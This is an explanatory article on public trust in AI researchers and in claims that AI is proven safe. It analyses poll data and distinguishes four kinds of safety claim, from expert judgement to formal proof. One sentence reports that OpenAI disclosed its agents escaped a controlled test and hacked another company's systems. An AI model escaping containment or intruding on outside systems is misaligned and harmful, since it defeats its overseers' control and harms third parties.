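# Public trust in AI researchers and in claims that AI has been proven safe

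## What does it mean to trust an expert's claim that AI is safe?

Public trust in AI researchers is the willingness of people outside the field to rely on what those who build and study AI say and do. This trust matters most for claims about safety. Hardly anyone who hears that an AI system is safe can check the claim, so most people have to decide whether to believe whoever is making it. Some companies now tell the public that mathematics proves a system is safe.

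In April 2026 the Glasgow company Kodamai launched a platform for AI agents (programs that take actions by themselves, such as ordering supplies) and called the agents "provably correct". City AM published the press release as *Kodamai Solves Enterprise AI's Hardest Problem*. Kodamai's first customer, the Saudi flour miller First Mills, is introducing the agents for purchasing, stock and quality control at four plants. The miller's finance chief said in the release that every operational decision would be provably correct.

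Kodamai cites real branches of mathematics, but it points to no proof that readers can look up and to nobody outside the company who has checked one. The finance chief is a customer. Kodamai also says "correct", which isn't quite the same as "safe". The company says it checks a language model's output against "typed interfaces", which are roughly rules about the form data must take. Such a rule might guarantee that an order for wheat goes to a registered supplier and asks for a positive number of tonnes, but not that the mill needs the wheat. The claim may well be true, but for now readers have only Kodamai's word for it and don't know exactly what the claim covers.

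### Researchers, leaders and trust

AI researchers are the people who study or build AI systems, in universities, companies or institutes. Pollsters often call them "scientists working on AI". AI company leaders are the executives of the firms that develop AI, and pollsters usually ask about them separately. The two groups can say different things. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade, The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who believes these two men might distrust AI companies because of what AI researchers told them, and a poll that asked only about "the AI industry" would miss this difference.

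Much of the debate among researchers is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still be dangerous, since a user may intend harm. The Decoder reported on a proposal for "provably safe" AI whose proponents argue that matching an AI's goals to human values does not by itself prevent misuse. They want the system to supply a proof of safety before each action. A researcher who reports progress on alignment is therefore not claiming that the system is safe.

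Trust is an attitude, so pollsters can measure it by asking people. Polling the public can't measure trustworthiness, which is whether a person or body deserves to be relied on. The wording of surveys can obscure the difference. In November 2026 the polling company YouGov asked, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). Although the question uses the word "trustworthy", the answers can only record what respondents think of those leaders.

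People also trust for different reasons. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, use a well-known framework from research on organisations, in which people judge others on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The three are separable, so a person can think an AI company's engineers brilliant and still doubt that the company would publish a bad test result. "A trusts B" is therefore too crude a statement, and Toreini and colleagues prefer "A trusts B to do X (or not to do Y) when Z holds". Trusting a company to write good software doesn't commit a person to trusting it to say when the software is dangerous, especially just before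 a product launch.

Greater public trust in AI safety claims can do harm as well as good. Suppose 30% of people believe each of ten safety claims, of which seven are sound and three are unsound. An advertising campaign then raises that to 60% for every claim, doubling belief in the unsound ones along with the sound ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the unsound claims do, and for a system that controls something important, the damage could easily outweigh the gain. It would be better for belief to rise in the sound claims and fall in the unsound ones. If the people making the claims haven't earned trust, the public is right to doubt them, and they should change their conduct rather than their publicity.

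### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement that an AI system is safe enough for some use, whatever the statement rests on. It helps to sort such claims by form. In an invented example, a mill wants to know whether it can leave an AI purchasing agent running overnight with nobody watching. The example does not describe anything Kodamai or First Mills has done.

1. An expert's judgement. An engineer who knows the system tells the mill that, in her view, it will be fine. This rests on her knowledge and her honesty.
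2. A test result. The developer runs the agent through a thousand simulated nights and it never places a ruinous order. This rests on how closely the simulated nights resemble real ones, and on how many there were. (Even if the resemblance is perfect, a thousand clean nights are compatible with a true failure rate of about three in a thousand, at the usual 95% standard.)
3. A safety case. The developer writes out a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the agent is safe enough for this mill: what could go wrong, what would stop it, and how anyone knows that the safeguard works. This rests on whether the steps connect and whether the evidence under each of them is any good. A safety case may contain proofs, but it doesn't need to.
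4. A safety proof. The developer demonstrates mathematically that the agent, as modelled, can never commit more than a fixed sum in one night. This rests on the model matching the real system, on the assumptions holding, and on the spending limit being the thing that the mill ought to worry about.

The list is ordered from least to most formal, which is not necessarily from weakest to strongest. A frank opinion from someone who has watched the agent for a year could be worth more than a proof of something trivial. Before anyone can prove anything about a program, as Metz writes in *Cyber Defence*, somebody has to write a formal specification of how the program should behave. A proof covers only what is in the specification. The scientific software company Lanyon AI (2026) is fairly precise about this when it calls it "mathematically impossible" for its generated code not to match its formal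 specification. That is a strong claim, but it doesn't establish that the specification describes the right behavior.

Headlines about safety claims tend to be less precise than the claims themselves. In 2017 Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye announced a formula to "prove safety" of self-driving cars. According to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017), the formula defines a state in which the car cannot be the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles do. The motoring journalist Edelstein's article is titled *Intel wants to use math to prove self driving cars are safe*, but the body more accurately describes a proof that the cars "aren't to blame". Passengers can still be hurt in an accident their car did not cause.

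What the proof is about also matters. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is a significant result because formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to prove that a program satisfies a specification, has historically taken experts years of effort. But Claude wrote the proofs, and they were about ordinary software. A reader skimming the announcement could see the words "AI", "proved" and "security" and think that Anthropic had proved something about how Claude behaves.

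### Four things a person might trust

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in at least four different things: AI products, AI researchers, AI companies, or one particular claim. People often trust one of these but not another. A student can use a chatbot every day and think poorly of the company that sells it. Toreini and colleagues point out that people may use an AI service they don't fully trust when they feel they have no alternative, so heavy use is weak evidence of trust.

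Trust in the technology and trust in the people behind it have different grounds, too. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, draw on earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who held that people trust a technology mainly for being useful and effective, and trust scientists or institutions for their perceived intentions and values. (Palm and colleagues then measured something else again, namely whether people think that science in general solves problems or creates new ones.)

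Headlines often merge trust in AI products with trust in AI researchers. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much of the time they thought they could trust "the information generated by AI". That question covers only the accuracy of what AI products generate. The Decoder headlined its report *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Readers could take "it" to include AI researchers, but thequ​estion didn't ask about them.

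For safety proofs, the kind of trust that matters is belief in a particular claim, which differs from trust in a product, company or leader. In principle, anyone competent can check a proof's steps and believe the claim without trusting the person who makes it. Non-specialists, who cannot check the technical argument, have to trust someone else's report that the proof is sound and that it covers what people care about. In published surveys, pollsters ask a great deal about products, companies and leaders, but very little about particular claims.

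### How to read a survey of trust

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, offered four answers on trust in the leaders of AI companies: a lot, some, not so much, or none at all. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a news report in Claims Journal, combined the last two groups and reported that these people said they "didn't trust" the leaders. That summary is defensible, but a person with "not so much" trust may still believe some of what an executive says.

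In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release, but the question did not define "prove". Respondents could answer yes whether they had crash tests or theorems in mind, so the result doesn't show how much the public wants mathematical proof. The item just above it in the published results is about AI helping to develop weapons or blackmailing users. If respondents heard the questions in that order, the earlier item may have pushed some of them towards yes.

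Pollsters also differ in how they choose respondents. For a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, recruits its panel by mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population (*Methodology*, 2026). Within each household, it selects the adult with the next birthday. According to a description published by Pew, the polling firm Ipsos also recruits its KnowledgePanel by address, and lends a device and an internet connection to households that have none. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers instead.

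An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys. Palm and colleagues used one to survey 1,330 American adults in 2024. They described it as "nationally representative" because it matched census figures on age, gender, education, region and race, but stated that it was not a probability sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also surveyed 1,330 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but it used a probability-based panel, so only its sample supports a margin of error in the ordinary sense. People who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, which could bias the results of a survey about AI.

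Probability panels are also vulnerable to nonresponse. Of the 5,835 panel members Pew approached in September and October 2026, 5,062 (87%) responded. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population on known characteristics. But they can't weight by trust in this way, because no census measures it. If people who distrust institutions are also less likely to answer surveys, weighting by age and education will only partly correct for their absence, and surveys would overstate trust.

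The margin of error covers one thing only, the luck of the draw. For a share near one half, with the usual 95% confidence, it is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported had 1,277. The square root of 1,277 is about 35.7, and 0.98 divided by 35.7 is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. If the pollster could repeat the same random draw many times, about 19 results in 20 would land within 2.7 points of the figure for the whole population. The stated margin was 3 points, which could be rounding or a small allowance for weighting.

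That allowance can be much larger. Weighting makes a sample less precise, as if it were smaller. Pollsters measure this loss of precision with a "design effect" and multiply the margin of error by its square root. In the Annenberg centre's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for 1,320 adults. The design effect of 1.67 raises that to about 3.5 points, the same as if the centre had interviewed only 790 people. Ipsos reported a smaller design effect, 1.16, for the 1,533 respondents in *American workers assess AI impact*.

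Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. Ipsos (2026) reported a margin of error of 2.8 points for all respondents in a May 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, but 5.5 points for Democrats alone. Changes over time are also uncertain, because both polls have sampling error. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, which The Straits Times reported as the highest since March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin on the difference is the single-poll margin times the square root of two, or roughly four points. The three-point rise may be real, but these two polls alone can't establish it.

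## How does the public rate AI scientists compared with other scientists?

Americans rate AI scientists (the usual survey term for AI researchers) well below scientists in general. In the winter of 2023–24, 28% of US adults agreed that "scientists working on artificial intelligence" are trustworthy, while 59% said so of "scientists". The gap was narrower for competence, with 49% calling AI scientists competent and 70% saying so of scientists. These percentages come from *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), a set of raw results from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

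*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses these data and a further round from February 2025 to compare public views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. The team chose climate science because Americans are politically divided over it. The respondents belong to a probability panel run by the research company SSRS. The team had earlier sorted the questionnaire's 13 questions into five factors: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit.

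### Who answered which questions

Each respondent rated only one group of scientists per interview. In November 2023, 767 panel members rated climate scientists and 771 rated scientists in general. In February 2024, SSRS asked the half of the panel that had rated scientists in general about AI scientists instead, and completed 779 interviews. The other half rated scientists in general.

In this half-sample design, nobody answered the 13 questions about two groups in the same interview. That helps because people who rate two groups side by side may exaggerate the difference between them. The design also makes the estimates less precise. With 779 respondents and the wave's design effect of 1.89, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 4.8 percentage points. The 31-point gap on trustworthiness is much larger than that, but a gap of three or four points wouldn't be.

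Walter and colleagues report sample sizes of 1,555 for 2024 and 1,716 for 2025, but these are for the whole panel. Each AI score is based on about half as many people. For 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) lists 859 people who rated scientists in general, which leaves at most 857 who could have rated AI scientists.

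### The scores

The table gives the average scores that Walter and colleagues report, on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher score is always more favourable to the scientists.

| Factor | Statement, worded favourably | Climate 2023 | AI 2024 | AI 2025 | Scientists 2024 | Scientists 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Are competent | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Credibility | Are trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
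| Credibility | Share my values | 3.31 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Prudence | Don't feel superior to others | 3.05 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Prudence | Don't create unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| Prudence | Don't cut corners to get grants and publish | 3.12 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| Unbiasedness | Give the public unbiased conclusions | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
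| Unbiasedness | Overcome human and political biases | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.13 | 3.19 |
| Benefit | Findings benefit the country | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.85 | 3.87 |
| Benefit | Findings benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.81 | 3.88 |
| Self-correction | Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.33 | 3.37 |
| Self-correction | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.90 | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.87 | 2.96 |
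| Self-correction | Act to prevent further fraud | 3.19 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.17 |

SSRS worded the prudence questions as criticisms and the scores are reversed so that high is good, which means a low score shows agreement with the criticism. For instance, 59% agreed that AI science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones" and 9% disagreed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Those answers give an average agreement of about 3.6, or about 2.4 when reversed. This is close to the published 2.26, and the remaining difference may come from weighting.

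Differences of less than about a tenth of a point are within sampling error. On the 13 questions combined, AI scientists scored significantly lower in both years than climate scientists and scientists in general, who did not differ significantly from each other. The overall rating of AI scientists didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more Americans had tried AI products by 2025. Walter and colleagues think this suggests that the low ratings are more than a passing panic about a new technology. They may be right, but one year is a short time to test that.

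### Which questions produce the gap

Walter and colleagues attribute the overall difference to the question about unintended consequences, where AI scientists received their lowest score in either year. That low score doesn't necessarily mean a large gap between AI scientists and others, because people rate all scientists poorly on prudence. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that scientists in general scored lowest on prudence out of five factors, and below the midpoint.

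Measured as a gap, unintended consequences has a lot of company. In 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.59 points on trustworthiness, 0.54 on benefit to people like the respondent, and 0.52 on both shared values and unintended consequences. The gaps on benefit to the country and on the two bias questions were between 0.4 and 0.5. If one simply adds up all 13 gaps, unintended consequences contributes about an eighth of the total. (In 2024 it did have the largest gap, 0.67, but benefit to people like the respondent was right behind at 0.66.)

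When the questions within each factor are averaged, the 2025 gap was 0.52 for benefit, 0.46 for credibility and 0.44 for unbiasedness, but only 0.23 for prudence and 0.11 for self-correction. The prudence gap is small because AI scientists scored almost the same as other scientists on feeling superior, and only slightly worse on cutting corners. The factors also warrant caution because Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a factor move together, was as low as 0.60 for some of them. The questions in those factors may measure rather different opinions.

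AI scientists in 2025 scored about two thirds of a point lower than climate scientists in 2023 on each of unintended consequences, trustworthiness and shared values. The two groups scored about the same on whether their findings benefit "people like me", with 3.34 for AI scientists and 3.29 for climate scientists, a difference within sampling error. The public sees less personal benefit in both AI and climate research than in science as a whole. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists' credibility slips* (2024) reported that, in the winter of 2023–24, 35% saw such a benefit from the work of AI scientists, 44% from that of climate scientists and 60% from that of scientists in general.

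### Incompetent, dishonest or reckless?

People might rate AI scientists low on prudence because they think these scientists are bad at their jobs, lie, or take risks with other people's safety. The shares for the separate questions in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2024 results provide a rough test of each explanation.

Only 11% of respondents disagreed that AI scientists are competent, and competence was AI scientists' highest score in both years. Their ratings on competence differ from those of other scientists mainly because more people neither agreed nor disagreed, 40% compared with 24% for scientists in general.

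Public views of AI scientists' honesty are harder to judge, since SSRS didn't ask whether they tell the truth. It found that 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, 27% disagreed and 45% did neither. Respondents were more negative about bias. Only 23% agreed that AI scientists give the public unbiased conclusions, and 38% disagreed, while for scientists in general 45% agreed and 23% disagreed. Researchers can be biased without lying, since someone who has spent ten years on a system may sincerely think it safer than it is. People who suspect this of AI scientists have a reason to discount a safety claim even if they think everyone involved is honest.

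The survey question closest to recklessness was whether scientists will cut corners to win grants and publish their work. Agreement was 43% for AI scientists and 40% for scientists in general, which is not a detectable difference. But the question suits professors better than company engineers, and it gives people who think AI firms rush out products to beat competitors no obvious way to say so. The survey may well have missed the kind of recklessness that worries people most.

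The question about unintended consequences doesn't fill that gap, because it concerns results rather than conduct. A careful scientist can make a discovery that other people misuse. Respondents may also have been thinking about the technology and not the scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its question was about the use of AI in science and technology and didn't mention scientists, yet 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that this use would have harmful unintended consequences. Valuable ones were expected by 51.7%, so many people expected both. If people give much the same answer whether or not the question mentions scientists, we can learn little from it about what they think of the scientists.

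The clearest doubt about AI scientists themselves is whether they share the public's values and act in its interest. Only 15% agreed that AI scientists share their values, and 35% disagreed. In a question separate from the 13, all 1,555 respondents in February 2024 said how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". For AI scientists, 12% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 36% for scientists, 39% for climate scientists and 41% for medical scientists. When "a moderate amount" is also counted, trust in AI scientists (46%) is closer to trust in business leaders (37%) than to trust in scientists (72%).

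In Toreini and colleagues' terms, people mostly see AI scientists as able but doubt their benevolence. Scientists in general get a milder version of this split rating. *'Follow the science'*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, cites earlier research in which people generally rated scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity. In the Annenberg figures, the share of people who call scientists trustworthy is 11 percentage points lower than the share who call them competent. For AI scientists, the gap is 21 points.

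That drop could matter more for AI scientists than for, say, geologists. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that perceived competence mattered about equally for trust in all of them, but perceived morality mattered more for scientists who work on contentious, publicly debated topics. AI is surely such a topic by now, so AI scientists probably can't make up for doubts about their intentions by being visibly good at their work.

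These results call for some caution because many respondents chose the middle answer. On each of the ten statements about AI scientists that offered one, between 32% and 55% neither agreed nor disagreed. Some of them may be torn, and others may never have thought about AI scientists before SSRS asked. We can't tell which from an average score near 3.

### Trust in scientists generally

AI scientists get low ratings even though most Americans still trust scientists in general. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports an October 2025 Pew survey of 5,111 US adults, in which 77% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That is lower than the 87% in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but about the same as in 2024. Respondents had similar confidence in the military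 and much less in business leaders and elected officials.

The fair comparison for AI scientists' 46% is the 72% that scientists in general received from the same respondents on the same question. Pew's 77% is not comparable because Pew offers four answers with no midpoint, while SSRS offers five with "a moderate amount" in the middle.

Public controversy does not always produce ratings like these. Vaccine scientists have faced years of political attacks, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Americans in February 2026 still trusted them at least a moderate amount to act in their interest, compared with 70% for scientists in general.

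British data suggest that trust in scientists depends heavily on who employs them. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, a chapter of the UK's Public Attitudes to Science survey for 2025, reports that 87% of respondents trusted university scientists to follow the rules and regulations of their profession. The figure was 69% for government scientists, 60% for those at pharmaceutical companies and 48% for those at other private companies, down from 57% in 2019.

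Ipsos didn't ask about AI scientists in that chapter, but its result is relevant to interpreting the American surveys. "Scientists working on artificial intelligence" could mean academics or company staff, and SSRS left respondents to decide which. Those who pictured a company laboratory may have rated AI scientists lower because of their employer rather than their field. A survey could separate the two by asking half the sample about AI scientists at universities and half about AI scientists at companies. The Annenberg surveys did not do this, so much of the gap between AI scientists and other scientists could reflect a difference in how people rate company and university scientists.

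Like Americans, many Britons choose the middle answer. While 65% said scientists are competent, only 43% said they are ethical, and 44% picked neither "ethical" nor "unethical" or said it depends. Yet 55% put ethical behaviour among the three most important traits for a scientist, more than chose competence (41%) or honesty (36%).

Surveys that ask the same questions about AI scientists and other scientists seem to come almost entirely from the United States. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* covers 71,922 respondents and finds that most people in most countries trust scientists, but it concerns scientists in general. Surveys comparing the two groups may exist in other countries, but until they turn up it would be unwise to assume that people in, say, India or Germany see AI scientists as Americans do.

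### How far the ratings divide by politics

AI scientists are unusual in being unpopular across the political spectrum. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The difference was 0.85 for scientists in general in both 2024 and 2025, while for AI scientists it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025.

They also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's ratings that is associated with ideology. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that ideology predicts a respondent's rating perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the rating at all.

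| | Ideology alone | Ideology and news habits |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| AI scientists, 2024 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

People who watched more Fox News gave lower ratings to climate scientists and to scientists in general. They also rated AI scientists slightly lower in 2024, but by 2025 that link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

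SSRS recorded news habits in early 2023, two years before people rated scientists, but those habits still predicted ratings of scientists in general well. The delay is therefore unlikely to explain the low $R^2$ for AI scientists. The low $R^2$ may partly reflect how little people have thought about AI scientists, since people with no settled opinion will give answers that nothing predicts. In that case, partisan opinions could still form once politicians give people a reason. Walter said that AI had not become politicized in the US, "at least not yet", in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

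No published 2026 survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center shows whether this is still true. In the February round, half of the 1,650 respondents answered the 13 questions about vaccine scientists and the other half answered them about scientists in general, so no one was asked about AI scientists. The centre's two other surveys that year covered opinions on AI but not on the people who develop it. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years. That gap could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between the parties is roughly seven points. The parties clearly disagreed about regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking the government had done too little.

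Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists more favorably than conservatives did in 2025, but Democrats were, if anything, more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effects in 2026, though that gap was small and may not be real. The questions and groups differ, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But if AI scientists become a partisan subject, Democrats won't necessarily defend them as they do climate scientists.

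The Wisconsin survey also found little partisan division over AI. Eom and colleagues report that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans placed AI in the top two categories of risk to society. In their detailed table, the responses rating AI as at least somewhat beneficial to society add up to 75.6% for Republicans and 75.5% for Democrats. Their summary instead gives 84.2% for Republicans, about ten points more than for Democrats or independents, but this looks like a slip because 84.2% is the Republican figure for risk.

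Eom and colleagues also write that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. This would be the most relevant result in their report, but they give no numbers for it. Their party figures for support of AI research aren't usable either. They are almost identical to the figures for federal funding of AI research and don't match the overall level of support for research (61.2%) reported elsewhere in the report, probably because someone pasted in the wrong table.

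In the same survey, people with a higher regard for science were much more likely to support AI research but only slightly less likely to see AI as a serious risk. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much they trust science as a source of knowledge and think scientists should have a say in public decisions. In the group with the highest regard for science, 74.9% supported AI research and 48.4% put AI in the top two categories of risk to society. In the group with the lowest, the figures were 50.2% and 52.9%.

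## Whom do people trust to say whether AI is safe?

Americans mostly prefer that independent experts test AI systems, rather than the government or the companies that build them. But fewer than half say they trust independent experts to make decisions about AI, and pollsters almost never say who these experts are. Pollsters also rarely ask directly who should judge whether AI is safe. They usually ask a related question, such as whether company leaders deserve trust or who should write the rules, so the exact wording matters.

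### AI companies and their leaders

Most American adults (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026. The poll found that 45% had none at all, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to a Korean news report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

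The Reuters/Ipsos poll followed a summer of bad news in which OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times. But many Americans already distrusted AI companies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

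In November 2026, Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders, lower than for any other group it asked about. Pew did not publish the other groups' figures alongside this one, but its earlier surveys allow a rough comparison. Scientists got their 77% on Pew's regular question about acting in the public's best interests. *Majority of Americans express low confidence in journalists* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that journalists got 43% on that question in December 2025. If Pew used the same question for tech leaders, they are about ten points below journalists.

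Pew's 33% is higher than Quinnipiac's 24%, but "tech leaders" includes people who have little to do with AI, and the answer scales may differ. Neither question is about judging safety.

Ratings of individual leaders vary more than the averages suggest. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey that asked Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. It also reports that 69% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir.

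Nadella also did best in a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters, which the consultancy Veleonis published in *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Negative views of him outnumbered positive ones by only 3 points, compared with 33 for Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 51 for Altman. This may be because people have known Microsoft's ordinary software for decades. Voters viewed Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon positively on balance, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI negatively. But a good reputation for other products doesn't seem to make voters trust a company with AI. When Veleonis asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, Google came first with just 10%, and 59% chose none or were unsure.

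AI companies are about as unpopular in the US as oil and gas companies, and much less unpopular than social media companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 27% of American adults said AI companies do more good than harm, and 37% said they do more harm than good. The figures were 25% and 40% for oil and gas companies, and 16% and 51% for social media companies.

British opinion looks harsher. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in autumn 2026, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular still. Despite TechRadar's headline, these figures measure whether people like AI companies, not whether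 they trust them, and people can dislike a company but still believe its safety tests.

Britons who use AI daily were the only group in which favourable opinions of AI companies (41%) outnumbered unfavourable ones (34%). Of those who had never used AI, 76% had an unfavourable opinion. Using AI might improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who already dislike the companies might avoid their products. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

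Trust varies widely outside Britain and the US. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that the public relations firm Edelman found trust in technology companies to be around 30 percentage points lower in the US than in China, with an even larger gap for AI companies. Jones attributes the high Chinese figure partly to tight control of information, which would make it a poor guide to how much Chinese companies deserve trust.

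Recent polls rarely ask about company researchers separately from their employers. The best hint is the Ipsos finding that far fewer Britons trust scientists at private companies than scientists at universities to follow the rules of their profession. This suggests people would discount a safety claim from a company researcher, but nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI.

### The government

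Most Americans also doubt that their government can regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed thought AI was advancing too quickly.

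The government does worse than the companies on these numbers, but Pew asked about the government's effectiveness, which is mostly a matter of ability, and about the companies' responsibility, which is mostly a matter of integrity. Someone who thinks that regulators mean well but don't understand AI, and that companies understand it perfectly well but put profit first, would answer "not too much" to both questions. No one could tell from the totals whose word on safety that person would take.

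Confidence in government regulation also depends on who is in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in government regulation. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Over the same period, the share who doubted companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. If a federal agency certified AI systems as safe, many people's trust in the certificates might change with the next election.

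In one survey that asked people to choose between the government and an AI company, more chose the government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new AI model. Verasight asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more, if they had to pick, "to determine whether the model is safe". The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

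This question comes closest to asking whom people believe about a safety claim, and most respondents didn't pick a side. They probably weren't saying that they knew little about AI in general, since 68% of American adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about it in the same month, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). Knowing who is right about one particular model is much harder, and for most people "not familiar enough" was the sensible answer.

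When Verasight also asked who should have the final say in such disputes in general, 49% said the government, 15% said AI companies, and 35% weren't sure. The government led even though the wording slightly favoured the companies, because only their answer included a reason, that they "understand the technology better than regulators".

### Independent experts and university researchers

In Anthropic's survey, 43% of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies, and 19% for state and local government. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI and has proposed mandatory independent testing. But the result is unflattering to AI companies, so Anthropic probably didn't bias the survey in their favour. The published margin of error of 0.6 points doesn't cover any bias in who joins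 an online panel.

The low score for international bodies is surprising, because another survey put some of them near the top. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The word "scientific" may explain much of the difference, since "international bodies" may make people think of diplomats instead of researchers. The institute's question was also about who *should* decide, and people may think an organisation is the right one for a job without trusting it to do the job well.

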